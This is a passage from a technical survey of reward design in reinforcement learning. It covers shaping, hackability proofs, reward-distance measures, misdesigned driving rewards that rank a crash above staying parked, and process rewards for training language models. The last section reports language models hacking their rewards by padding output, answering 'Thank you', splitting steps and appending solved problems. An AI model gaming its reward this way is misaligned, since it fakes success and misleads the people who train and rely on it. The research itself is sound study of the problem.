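| Remembers where it has looked | 1,153 |

The successful guidance rewarded the bird for taking actions it had not taken recently in the same situation. The best combination found had a weight of 0.989 on variety and 0.147 on a worm. An agent that could maximise this reward exactly would probably give up some worms for variety, for example by walking into walls. But for a bird without a memory, the same bonus produced a reasonably systematic search.

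### Rewards made for limited agents

Sorg and colleagues conclude from such results that designers should often give agents goals that differ from the designers' own, because agents are usually limited in some way. They build on *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, where Singh and colleagues define the optimal reward for a given agent as the one that leads to the highest expected score on a separate measure, across the environments the agent might face. By this definition, two agents can need different rewards for the same task.

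One of their examples shows how much the best reward can differ from the score. An agent has to open one of two boxes and eat the food inside at once, before it escapes. In one version, no food appears for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps, so an agent rewarded only for eating has nothing to learn from until then. The best of some 54,000 reward functions also rewarded having a box half open, so agents trained on it had already learned to open boxes when the food arrived.

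How much a tuned reward helps depends on the agent's limitations. In another version of the corridor task, the bird could see the worm but plan only a fixed number of moves ahead. At intermediate planning depths, the bonus for variety helped a great deal, sometimes as much as planning two moves further. The bird was never more than eight moves from eating the worm, and once it could plan that far, the designer's own reward was optimal. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never needs a different reward.

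Tuned rewards sometimes worked in new conditions. Sorg and colleagues gave a bird a faulty model of its surroundings and tuned a reward that penalised it for entering places where its predictions went wrong. In a second environment, with a different kind of modelling problem, the bird got 782 worms per 10,000 steps using the reward from the first environment, compared with 806 using one tuned there and 335 using a reward for worms alone. The learner was the same in both environments, so this is evidence of transfer between environments, not between algorithms.

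The acrobot, a two-link arm that has to swing its tip above a line as quickly as possible, is a less reassuring example. For nearly all the Q-learning agents tested, the best reward was about −0.1 + h per step, where h is the height of the tip and the line is at 0.5. Because this rewards height rather than speed, an arm that could keep h above 0.1 on average without crossing the line could increase its undiscounted return indefinitely by never finishing. The agents didn't find a way to do this, if one exists, and they finished sooner than agents trained on the task reward.

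Although their conclusions seem to differ, researchers in this tradition and those who study overfitting both judge an agent by a measure separate from the reward it trains on, and both find that the best training reward depends on the learner. Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, separate the reward that evaluates behaviour from the one that guides the agent, just as Booth and colleagues recommend. The practical difference is how long the reward is used with the agent it was tuned for. Tuning a reward to a particular agent makes sense if the designer will use only that agent, but is risky if other people will reuse the reward or the designer will later replace the algorithm.

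Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) automate the tuning in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*. An inner loop trains the agent on a mixture of the task reward and the designer's guidance, and an outer loop adjusts the mixture to improve the agent's return on the task reward alone. If the guidance is misleading, the outer loop can reduce its weight to zero. The learned reward can also correct for errors in the algorithm's updates, but another algorithm would have different errors and might need a different mixture.

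### Comparing algorithms fairly

Suppose a researcher compares DDQN with A2C using the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1]. DDQN scores about nine times as high, although A2C might have done much better with the plain metric. Booth and colleagues raise the same concern about ablation studies, in which researchers remove one component of an algorithm to see what it contributes. If they tuned the reward with the component in place, removing the component may lower performance even if it has no general value. The problem is worse when the tuned reward is also the measure of success.

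Uneven tuning of algorithms' settings can distort comparisons between them. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recounts how one team reported that its SimPLe method outperformed the older Rainbow on a set of Atari games, and another team then showed that Rainbow was much stronger when properly tuned. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) studied variants of PPO and concluded that some apparent improvements may come from a greater reliance on tuning. A guidance reward adds more numbers to tune, and using the same reward for every algorithm may look fair but favour the one it was designed with.

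One remedy is to test each reward in many contexts. Muslimani and colleagues trained 540 agents to score a single reward, ten for each combination of three algorithms, six learning rates and three exploration rates. This makes the score less likely to depend on a lucky pairing of reward and algorithm, but the three algorithms were Q-learning and two close relatives, so a high average is weak evidence that the reward would work with PPO. Another remedy is to tune the reward separately for each algorithm, with equal effort, and to compare the agents on the task metric.

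Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues tested part of the overfitting claim on larger tasks in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024). They trained PPO agents to land a simulated spacecraft, varying one algorithm setting and one reward weight at a time over a 100 × 100 grid. The best value of one often depended on the other, to varying degrees. They then used an automatic search to tune rewards and settings together for PPO and another algorithm, SAC, on four tasks, including a walking humanoid and a robot arm that wipes a table. Tuning both together significantly beat the baseline on half of the tasks and was competitive on the rest, with little extra computation.

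This supports Booth and colleagues' suggestion that fixing the reward first and tuning everything else afterwards can be a mistake. It does not directly test overfitting, which would require moving a tuned reward to a different algorithm. Joint tuning may even worsen overfitting, because it fits the reward more closely to one learner.

Designers therefore need to recheck the reward when they switch to a stronger learner. Guidance that compensated for the old learner's limits may no longer be needed. If the reward is valid but overfit, the new agent may learn slowly until the designer rescales the reward or adjusts the settings. If the reward is invalid, the new agent may do worse because it is better at finding the wrong optimum, and adjusting the settings could make that more likely. Since performance drops in both cases, it helps to train the new learner on the plain task reward as well.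 If it does better there, the old guidance is holding it back.

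## How to test whether a reward ranks outcomes as intended

Training tests the reward and the learner together, so a good result can hide a fault in the reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who likes A best, then B, then C, and a reward that ranks A first but C above B. The trained agent goes to A, so nobody notices the error until A becomes unreachable and the agent goes to C. A designer can catch such errors without training an agent, by calculating the returns of a few chosen runs and checking their order.

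### Outcomes and gambles

Knox calls a reward function perfectly *aligned* if its expected return ranks outcomes, and gambles over outcomes, as the people concerned would. Suppose a self-driving car has a return of 10 for reaching its destination, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. These returns rank the three outcomes correctly. But a car that arrives nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked, even though most people would leave such a car parked.

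If p is the probability of arriving, driving and parking have the same expected return when 10p − 50(1 − p) = 0, so p = 5/6. Driving therefore has the higher expected return whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six. To lower this acceptable risk to one in ten, the designer would have to set the crash reward at −90, and to lower it to one in ten thousand, at −99,990. All of these rewards rank the three outcomes in the same order, so the designer can distinguish them only by comparing how they rank gambles over those outcomes.

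### Rewards that favour a crash

*Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) is the review mentioned earlier of 19 self-driving papers, 13 of which shaped their rewards. Knox and colleagues studied ten of the papers closely, usually with help from the papers' authors. Eight of the ten used shaping, and none of those eight kept it separate from the task reward, used a method known to preserve the optimal policy, or discussed whether its shaping was safe.

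The hints included rewards for overtaking and for staying near the middle of the lane, and penalties for changing lanes. These usually encourage good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. One team reported that its car in a racing game missed the best line round the track partly because the reward kept it in the centre.

Knox and colleagues then compared a run in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked run. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information to calculate both returns, and in seven of those nine, the run that ended in a crash had the higher return.

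A simple progress bonus can rank a crash above staying parked. In Knox's illustration, a car earns 1 for each step of progress and loses 1 for crashing. Four good steps and a crash give a return of 3, and staying parked gives 0. One published reward, used with the driving simulator CARLA, gave 1 point for each metre of progress and deducted at most 0.00002 for collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, a drive that ended in a crash halfway would have a return of about 500. Another published reward gave up to 1 point per step for speed and deducted 10 for a collision, so ten steps at top speed offset the penalty for a crash.

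The progress bonus in Knox's illustration is nearly potential-based. If the potential is the number of steps of progress so far and there is no discounting, each good step raises it by 1. The mistake is that the car still has a potential of 4 after it crashes. Setting the final potential to zero, as Grześ recommends, would subtract 4 points on the last step. The crash would then have a return of −1, below the 0 for staying parked. A successful trip would also lose its progress points, so the task reward would have to include points for arriving.

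Even when progress is used to measure success at the task, it can misrank options with uncertain outcomes. Knox and colleagues compare a service that always drops its passengers off halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both average 50% progress, but the researchers would much rather use the second.

### Kilometres per collision

Two of the nine rewards ranked parking above the crash, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk those two would tolerate. They found the probability p at which driving and parking had equal returns, and converted it to a distance:

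kilometres per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

The fraction is the number of completed trips per crash, and the 0.5 is the half-trip that ends in the crash. With returns of 10, 0 and −50, p is 5/6, so the car completes five trips for each crash. If trips are 10 kilometres long, the reward favours driving if the car averages more than 55 kilometres per crash.

Even the strictest of the nine rewards would have scored driving above not driving for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers estimated a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 would. Their estimate is rough, because they multiplied the rate of police-reported collisions for this age group by 37 to allow for alcohol, but the gap is too large for this to matter much. One of the nine rewards came from the racing game and should not be held to the standard of real roads.

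Knox and colleagues calculated returns without discounting, although nearly all the papers discounted rewards during training. Discounting would probably not correct the seven rewards that ranked the crash higher, because it shrinks a penalty at the end of a run more than the progress rewards before it.

A designer might keep the collision penalty low because a beginner crashes often. With a realistic penalty, it may correctly learn that it should not drive, and so never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer could start from a better policy, or treat the low penalty as temporary guidance and raise it to its true value as the car's driving improves. The task reward would have the right tolerance for risk throughout. The designer also has to check how the algorithm handles large numbers. If it clips every reward to between −1 and 1, a penalty of 1,000,000 for a collision becomes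 no larger than a reward of 1 for arriving.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

Comparing a few runs can reveal a fault but cannot rule one out. That would take ungameability, the strict condition described earlier, under which raising the shaped return never lowers the task return. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), the conference version of their paper on reward gaming, call two reward functions *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

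J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. The definition depends on the environment and on which policies are allowed.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the designer rewards only the attic. Cleaning just the attic then earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer to have those two clean. If the designer rewards both the attic and the bedroom, a set of rooms that earns more reward than another is never worse for the owner. The designer's reward and the owner's are then an unhackable pair, as long as the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms.

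That changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and another cleans both the attic and the kitchen with probability 0.9 and otherwise does nothing. The first earns a reward of 1 from the designer and is worth 1 to the owner. The second earns 0.9 on average but is worth 1.8. A robot that switched from the second policy to the first would raise its reward and leave the owner worse off.

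Skalse and colleagues prove that pairs of rewards are nearly always hackable. They assume finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, and no unreachable states. Rewards and policies depend only on the present situation, and policies may choose actions at random. If two rewards are unhackable over all such policies, then either they rank every policy identically, or one of them gives every policy the same expected return and so cannot guide the agent.

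The reasoning is simplest for an agent that may choose a policy at random at the start and then stick to it. If two rewards never disagree, some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. Under each reward, any other policy π has the same expected return as a mixture that picks the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. If λ were 0.4 under the first reward and 0.6 under the second, the mixture with λ = 0.5 would have a higher expected return than π under the first reward and a lower one under the second, so the rewards would disagree. The two values of λ must therefore be equal for every policy, so the rewards rank all policies alike. The proof is harder for policies that depend only on the current state. It uses the fact that expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state.

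Potential-based shaping is an exception to the theorem because, as shown earlier, it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) quotes a result that, for a known environment with γ below 1, two rewards rank all policies alike only if potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive number and redistribution among next states can turn one into the other. Any other guidance that has an effect must therefore be hackable.

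Restricting the policies to a finite set can help. Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, including the set of all policies without randomness, every reward forms an unhackable pair with some other reward that isn't constant and ranks the policies differently. The second reward may treat two policies as equal where the first prefers one, just as the robot's reward treats cleaning the attic as equal to cleaning both the attic and the kitchen. But considering only policies within some margin of the best, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness, does not help. Both sets still allow small changes of behaviour in every direction, which is enough for the theorem to apply.

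Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a pair of reward functions as hackable even if they disagree only about a complicated policy that no agent would find while maximising the proxy, and it treats tiny disagreements like large ones. Nearly every useful bonus fails this test, including harmless ones. A designer choosing between bonuses needs to know how far each departs from the task reward.

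### Measuring the distance between rewards

Simply subtracting one reward function from another would give the wrong answer, because two rewards can differ greatly in their numbers and still rank every policy alike. Gleave and colleagues therefore designed a distance, *EPIC*, that ignores potential-based shaping and scale. Its first step replaces each reward R with a standard version:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

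The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions, the same one for S and S′. The formula adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′ and subtracts the average reward for leaving s. The last term centres the result. If someone has added γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R, and m is the average potential, the expectation changes by

γ(γm − Φ(s′)) − (γm − Φ(s)) − γ(γm − m) = −γΦ(s′) + Φ(s)

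The first step standardises both rewards, which exactly cancels potential-based shaping. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the standardised rewards over a chosen range of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale and potential-based shaping, and 1 for rewards that are exact opposites after standardisation.

In a made-up example, a robot can be on either of two squares, A and B, and can move or stay at each step. It earns 1 for every step that ends on B, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The designer adds a bonus for moving from A to B. All four transitions have equal weight in the calculation.

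| Guidance | EPIC distance from the task reward | Best policy under the shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Stay on B |
| Bonus of 1 | 0.22 | Stay on B |
| Bonus of 2 | 0.36 | Go back and forth |
| Bonus of 2 from a potential | 0 | Stay on B |

The distance grows steadily with the bonus, but the best policy changes suddenly at a bonus of about 1.1. The designer could not tell from a distance of 0.22 or 0.36 whether the bonus was above or below that value.

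Gleave and colleagues prove that if an agent follows the best policy for one reward, its loss on another is at most a constant times the EPIC distance between the two. On a 4 × 4 grid with four actions, a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of 1 or −1 everywhere, that constant can reach about 1.6 million when all transitions have equal weight. No policy on that grid can lose more than 200, so in this worst case the bound is uninformative unless the distance is below about 0.0001. Their experiments are a better reason to use EPIC, because it predicted how well agents trained on a learned reward would perform.

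Later distances address other weaknesses. EPIC averages over transitions that may be impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that this means evaluating a learned reward outside its training data, where its values are inaccurate, and proposes DARD, which stays closer to transitions that can occur. Data can also be scarce. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) note that a 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Their distance, SRRD, adds further averages to the standardising step so that missing transitions distort it less.

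The STARC distances give stronger guarantees. They bound the worst-case loss from above and below for any pair of policies, not just optimal ones. Unlike EPIC, they also ignore redistribution of reward among next states. That is right if the agent will stay in the environment for which the designer calculated the distance. Elsewhere, a redistribution can mislead the agent even if the STARC distance is zero, as it did on the drier floor. STARC also needs the transition probabilities and, in some versions, the values of a policy. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that calculating those values can take almost as much work as training an agent.

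All these distances compare one reward with another, so a designer who has a trusted task reward can use them to check R + F against it. They cannot show whether the task reward matches what people want.

### Comparing a reward with people's rankings

The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* compares a reward directly with human judgements. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani and colleagues ask a person to compare pairs of runs, or pairs of gambles over runs, and then check whether the expected returns under the reward agree. The coefficient is a form of Kendall's rank correlation, described earlier, that allows for ties:

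σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's judgement.

In the driving example, the items are arriving, staying parked, crashing and the 90/10 gamble, which form six pairs. The reward ranks five pairs correctly but puts the gamble above parking, so σ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. This score does not measure how serious the disagreement is. It would be the same if the reward allowed a crash on one trip in nine, or if its only mistake were a harmless misranking of two slightly different arrivals.

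Potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged only if the two items in each pair start from the same state or the same distribution of states. Otherwise, shaping subtracts a different starting potential from each item's return and can reverse their order. The proof also assumes that runs never end. If a clip stops partway through a task, the potential of its last state remains in the return and can change the coefficient.

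In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of rewards for the Hungry Thirsty grid. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without help, 93% when they could see each reward's coefficient, and 95% when they could also see a chart of the rankings. They also rated the work as less demanding with this help. But the "expert" ranking of 12 runs used to calculate the coefficient came from the task metric, which the researchers also used to judge the agents. The study therefore shows that practitioners make good use of a coefficient based on a perfect ranking, but it provides little evidence about coefficients based on a real person's ranking.

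In the 2026 follow-up by Muslimani and colleagues, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, one of the researchers compared 148 pairs of Lunar Lander clips, and the practitioners adjusted their reward weights to match 15 of those comparisons. All of them could see the returns of both clips in every pair. Six also saw the coefficient, which only summarised the same information. Agents trained on the rewards these six designed landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, against the 20% reported earlier for the five who did not see it. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.042), but its size is very uncertain, with standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points. Seeing the coefficient didn't save much work either, since practitioners who saw it changed their weights 44 times on average, only six fewer than the others.

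Muslimani and colleagues therefore had a computer adjust the weights to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the usual method of learning from comparisons and 100% for the simulator's standard reward. The difference between 70% and 50% could easily be chance. The smooth version should cope better with mistaken judgements, because it stops responding to a comparison when the reward is far from matching it. The usual method responds more strongly to such comparisons, so a few wrong labels can change the weights a lot.

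### From stated objectives to a reward

These tests start from an existing reward, whereas *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) starts from the objectives. The designer lists what the task should achieve and asks why each item matters, so "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time" and "avoid tolls" becomes "minimise cost". Asking why is meant to remove advice about how to do the task, because much shaping gets into rewards as such advice. The designer then finds a measurable variable for each objective, such as trip duration in seconds.

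The last step sets the weights by asking about hypothetical trade-offs. Someone who would rather save ten minutes than four dollars, but would rather save eight dollars than ten minutes, values a minute at between 40 and 80 cents. The next question would compare ten minutes with six dollars. With more than two variables the geometry is harder, but the aim is still to choose each question so that either answer rules out a large share of the remaining weights.

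Shi and Knox report no experiments. One part of their method also seems to work against its purpose. To reduce the number of variables, it lets the designer replace an outcome with causes that are easier to measure, although the first step was supposed to prevent rewarding causes in place of outcomes. One of their examples measures collisions by peak acceleration, which would barely register a slow collision with a pedestrian and would penalise hard braking that avoided one.

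### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer can have the agent allow for the possibility that the reward may be wrong. *Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, assumes that the designer chose a reward because it led to good behaviour in the environments the designer had in mind. The agent considers many possible true rewards and gives more weight to those under which that behaviour would have scored well. In a new environment, it can avoid actions that would be bad under some of the likely candidates.

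Participant P23's reward in the expert study, which worked only when the food and water were in adjacent corners, shows how considering more than one possible true reward might help. A true reward for eating would explain the agent's behaviour in that layout, but so would one that gave freedom from thirst the value P23 assigned it. When the food and water are in opposite corners, these two candidates favour different behaviour. An agent that took the written reward literally would stay at the water, while one that considered both candidates would at least have a reason to ask its designer which was intended.

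The method depends on the written reward having worked in at least one setting. In the expert study, 5 of the 30 submitted rewards failed even in the easier placements, so the agent would be drawing conclusions from a mistake in those cases. The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes one close to the true reward. According to Knox and colleagues, reward-learning methods have traditionally assumed that the designer already knows which features matter and that only their weights are unknown.

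### Plotting both returns

Knox advises writing an unshaped task reward, R, first and keeping any guidance in a separate function, F. The designer can then test whether R matches what people want by comparing how R ranks chosen runs with how people rank them. Plotting the returns under R and R + F during training shows whether R rises as the agent learns to maximise R + F.

The two curves are especially useful with potential-based shaping. If both returns use the same discount factor, runs start from the same mix of states and final potentials are zero, the gap between the curves should equal the average starting potential and stay constant, except for random variation. If the gap drifts, the programmer has probably left out γ or mishandled the ends of runs. With other kinds of guidance, the gap may change for harmless reasons, but a task return that falls while the shaped return rises is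 a clear warning, though it may come late. Skalse, Howe and colleagues cite experiments in which both returns rose for a long time before the true one suddenly collapsed.

The designer should also report the task return using the task's own discount factor, which may differ from the algorithm's. Knox recommends no discounting for tasks that end. At ten steps per second and γ = 0.99, a crash one minute ahead has about 0.2% of its full weight, so a plot of discounted return could look good even if the car crashed on every long trip.

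### When people's rankings are missing or inconsistent

People easily agree on how to rank a crash and a parked car. Few could say offhand whether they would accept one collision in 100,000 kilometres or in 200,000, yet the collision penalty depends on the answer. People who compare short clips also tend to judge both what happened in each clip and where it seems to be heading. A reward fitted to such judgements can repeat the error of the experts who set a state's reward according to what was likely to follow from it.

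Judgements can also contradict one another. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward can match more than two of the three preferences, so the highest possible coefficient is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Muslimani and colleagues assume in their 2025 paper that this does not happen. When judgements do conflict, a low coefficient may be due to the judgements rather than the reward, and the designer has to go back to the person who made them.

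People with consistent preferences may still disagree about which outcomes are better. Knox and colleagues list passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers, regulators and local residents among those with an interest in how a car drives, and note that the weight given to each will vary from place to place. A passenger in a hurry and a pedestrian at the kerb may want different collision penalties. Both can use the kilometres-per-collision test to see what a given penalty implies, but somebody still has to choose the penalty.

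## Guidance rewards for language models, and rewards written by them

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model first learns to predict the next word of existing text. Developers then use rewards to train it to solve problems correctly or to write responses that people like.

### How a response becomes a run

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) treats writing a response as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and an action adds the next step of the response, such as a line of working. The reward normally comes once, at the end. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A request such as "write a polite letter" has no known answer, so a second model,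 trained on people's choices between pairs of responses, gives the whole response a *preference score*.

A single reward at the end doesn't show which steps were correct. A solution with nineteen sound steps and a mistake in the last one gets the same 0 as a solution that is wrong throughout. With many training methods, the model also learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, as with the bug-fixing model described earlier. Trainers therefore add *process rewards* for intermediate steps. These usually come from a *process reward model*, which estimates whether each step is correct. The labels for training one are expensive. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) note in *ScalePRM* that the most widely used set has 800,000 human labels but covers only 12,000 problems.

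Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and every step that looks sound earns 0.1. A five-step solution with the right answer earns 1.5, but a twenty-step solution with the wrong answer earns 2.0. The trainer could instead give each step a reward equal to the change it makes to the estimated chance of success, and set that estimate to zero once the model has answered. In the table, the estimate starts at 0.4 for both solutions, and there is no discounting.

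| Solution | Reward for the answer | Total with 0.1 per step | Estimate just before the end | Total with changes in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, right answer | 1 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1 + 0.5 − 0.9 = 0.6 |
| 20 steps, wrong answer | 0 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0 + 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 |

Both totals in the last column are 0.4 below the reward for the answer, so the ranking depends only on the answer. This is potential-based shaping, with the estimate as the potential. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that the usual conditions on the discount factor and the final potential also apply to responses of limited length, and that the potential can depend on everything written so far.

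If the final estimate isn't set to zero, a convincing style can earn more reward than an accurate one. Suppose one way of working gets 60% of answers right and ends with an estimate of 0.5, while another gets 50% right but reads so well that it ends with an estimate of 0.9. Their average rewards are then 0.7 and 1.0.

Setting the final potential to zero also limits how the guidance can help. Some methods give each response a single total and compare it with the totals of other attempts at the same problem. Correct shaping lowers all these totals by the same 0.4, so it doesn't affect the comparison and can help only methods that credit steps separately. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) claims policy invariance for a bonus that rewards good thinking, but its shaping terms add up to the bonus for the finished response. The final potential is therefore not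 zero, and setting it to zero would remove the bonus.

### Padding and repetition

A language model cannot literally return to an earlier state, because its text only gets longer. But it can keep writing steps that score as well as the last one. *ViStep-RL* (2026), which concerns models that work through long visual tasks, therefore looks for loops in the measure of progress instead of loops in the state. Let F(φ, ψ) be the reward for moving from progress φ to progress ψ. The paper proves that no loop pays anything if, and only if, F is a difference:

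F(φ, ψ) = h(ψ) − h(φ)

The proof defines h(x) as F(0, x) and requires any path that returns to its starting point to give zero total reward. Going from 0 to x and back therefore gives F(x, 0) = −h(x). Going from 0 to φ, then to ψ, then back to 0 gives h(φ) + F(φ, ψ) − h(ψ) = 0, which rearranges to the formula F(φ, ψ) = h(ψ) − h(φ). Rewarding the current level of progress at every step violates this requirement. A model could do everything except answer, then stay where it was and collect reward until time ran out, much like the warehouse robot that stopped with the goal in view.

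Several groups have seen models exploit step rewards by padding their output. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports severe reward hacking through repetition. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), a model wrote sentences that were correct but added no information. A model in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) learned to repeat identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

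A process reward can also encourage a model to write too little. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the logarithm of a step's probability of being correct as a possible process reward. This logarithm is never positive, so adding a step can never raise the total. If each step is 90% likely to be correct, twenty steps total about −2.1 and five total about −0.5, so the model has a reason to write as few steps as possible.

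### Changing how step scores combine

Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on human labels and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 8,000 mathematics problems. When they summed the scores for each solution's steps, the training run collapsed at step 25. In an example they analyse, the planning steps scored well, but the steps that carried out the plan contained errors and scored badly. Summing the scores therefore taught the model to write plans without solving the problems.

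Process reward models are also used to pick the best of several finished solutions, which people usually rank by their worst step. Cheng and colleagues' remedy was to apply the same rule in training. Each step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get zero. Adding good steps can't raise the minimum, so padding a solution no longer increases the return. Unlike potential-based shaping, this changes what the model maximises.

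| Reward used in training | Average on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 39.5% |
| Step scores, summed | about 30% by step 80 |
| Checked answers only | 48.3% |
| Lowest step score | 49.3% |
| Lowest step score, plus checked answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

The last three figures come from the best version saved during each run. The 49.3% also appears to be a mistake, since the five scores behind it average 48.3%. Almost all of the mixed reward's lead over step scores alone comes from one benchmark, where it scored 82.5% against 60.0%. The mixed reward also helped two other models, by 2 and 3 percentage points.

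Scoring a response by its minimum step score delayed reward hacking but did not end it. At training step 270, the model trained only on step scores began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model scores each step without seeing what follows, so it could not detect that a harmless opening was the entire response. Using the minimum removes the incentive to write more, but a response with a single harmless step can still score very well.

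Rahman and colleagues tried bounding the score. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model, on 17,000 problems, with the reward

0.4 × (share of steps judged correct) + 0.6 × (verdict on the whole solution)

where both judgements came from a process reward model with no access to the answers. This can never exceed 1, but a model can still raise the share by splitting its correct steps. A solution with one bad step in five has a share of 0.8. If the model spreads the same good work over nineteen steps, the share is 0.95. The model learned to do this, and the reward performed worst of the four that Rahman and colleagues tried.

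Another version gave each correct step in a K-step solution a reward of 1/K, and the model put its whole solution into one step. In a third exploit, the model appended an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The process reward model graded that problem, so the reward was perfect while accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by requiring exactly one answer with nothing after it.

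Their best method uses step judgements only to decide which steps the verdict applies to, so correct steps in a rejected solution are not penalised and wrong steps in an accepted one are not rewarded. It averaged 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for rewards based on the verdict alone and 38% for rewards based on checked answers. It still led to step-splitting unless the researchers penalised extra steps. None of these rewards is potential-based.

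A simpler approach lets the checked answer override the step scores. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) gives a correct answer a base reward of 1 whatever its steps look like, uses step scores for most wrong answers, and deducts 0.3 for going in circles. This reward isn't potential-based either, since a wrong answer with good steps earns more than one with bad steps.

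### Paying for progress

Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, came closer to the potential-based form. They divide a solution into segments, usually eight. At each boundary they interrupt the model several times, make it answer within 16 tokens (words or parts of words), and take the share of correct answers as the potential Φ. Each segment then receives

answer reward + 0.3 × [γₖΦ(next boundary) − Φ(this boundary)]

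The discount γₖ falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the segment gets longer. A very long segment that leaves the potential at 0.8 therefore loses 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.024, so the model is penalised for length that brings no progress.

They compared this with training on answers alone, using three models and five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Answers only: accuracy | Answers only: tokens | With progress reward: accuracy | With progress reward: tokens |
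|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1% | 6,111 | 54.7% | 4,165 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6% | 5,416 | 59.4% | 3,765 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% | 9,650 | 77.5% | 7,404 |

The length penalty had to be set carefully. When the researchers let γₖ fall as low as 0.7, the model avoided the penalty by cutting its reasoning short, and its performance collapsed.

Ai and colleagues deliberately modify potential-based shaping because the original objective does not penalise long answers. Their discount varies with length, and they don't set the final potential to zero. Instead of policy invariance, they prove that if the weight on the shaping is below 0.5, every correct solution has a higher total than every incorrect one. Like the soccer scores of Andre and Teller, this ranks known outcomes but doesn't cover choices between different probabilities of those outcomes. The possible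 harm is limited, though. Their proof counts the answer reward once per segment, so with eight segments a right answer adds 8 to the total, while raising the final estimate from 0 to 1 adds 0.3. Ignoring the length penalty, a more convincing style could earn a higher average total only if it were less than 4 percentage points less accurate.

They also criticise an earlier progress bonus by Qu and colleagues, which credits a segment with R + α(R − Φ), where R is the answer reward and Φ is the potential at the start of the segment. Ai and colleagues argue that a model could gain by getting into a bad position and then recovering, and they did see the potential drop more often late in training with this bonus. The formula does not explain the drops, because Φ is fixed by the time a segment begins and so cannot favour one continuation over another. It is equal to the remaining return when the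 answer reward is (1 + α)R and the shaping uses the potential αΦ, set to zero at the end. The drops may have come from noisy estimates or from some other part of the training.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) credits a step only if it raises the model's confidence in the right answer above its level after every previous step. Each credit is the increase in a potential, the highest confidence so far, but again the potential's final value is not zero. The method uses these credits to decide which steps to penalise for length.

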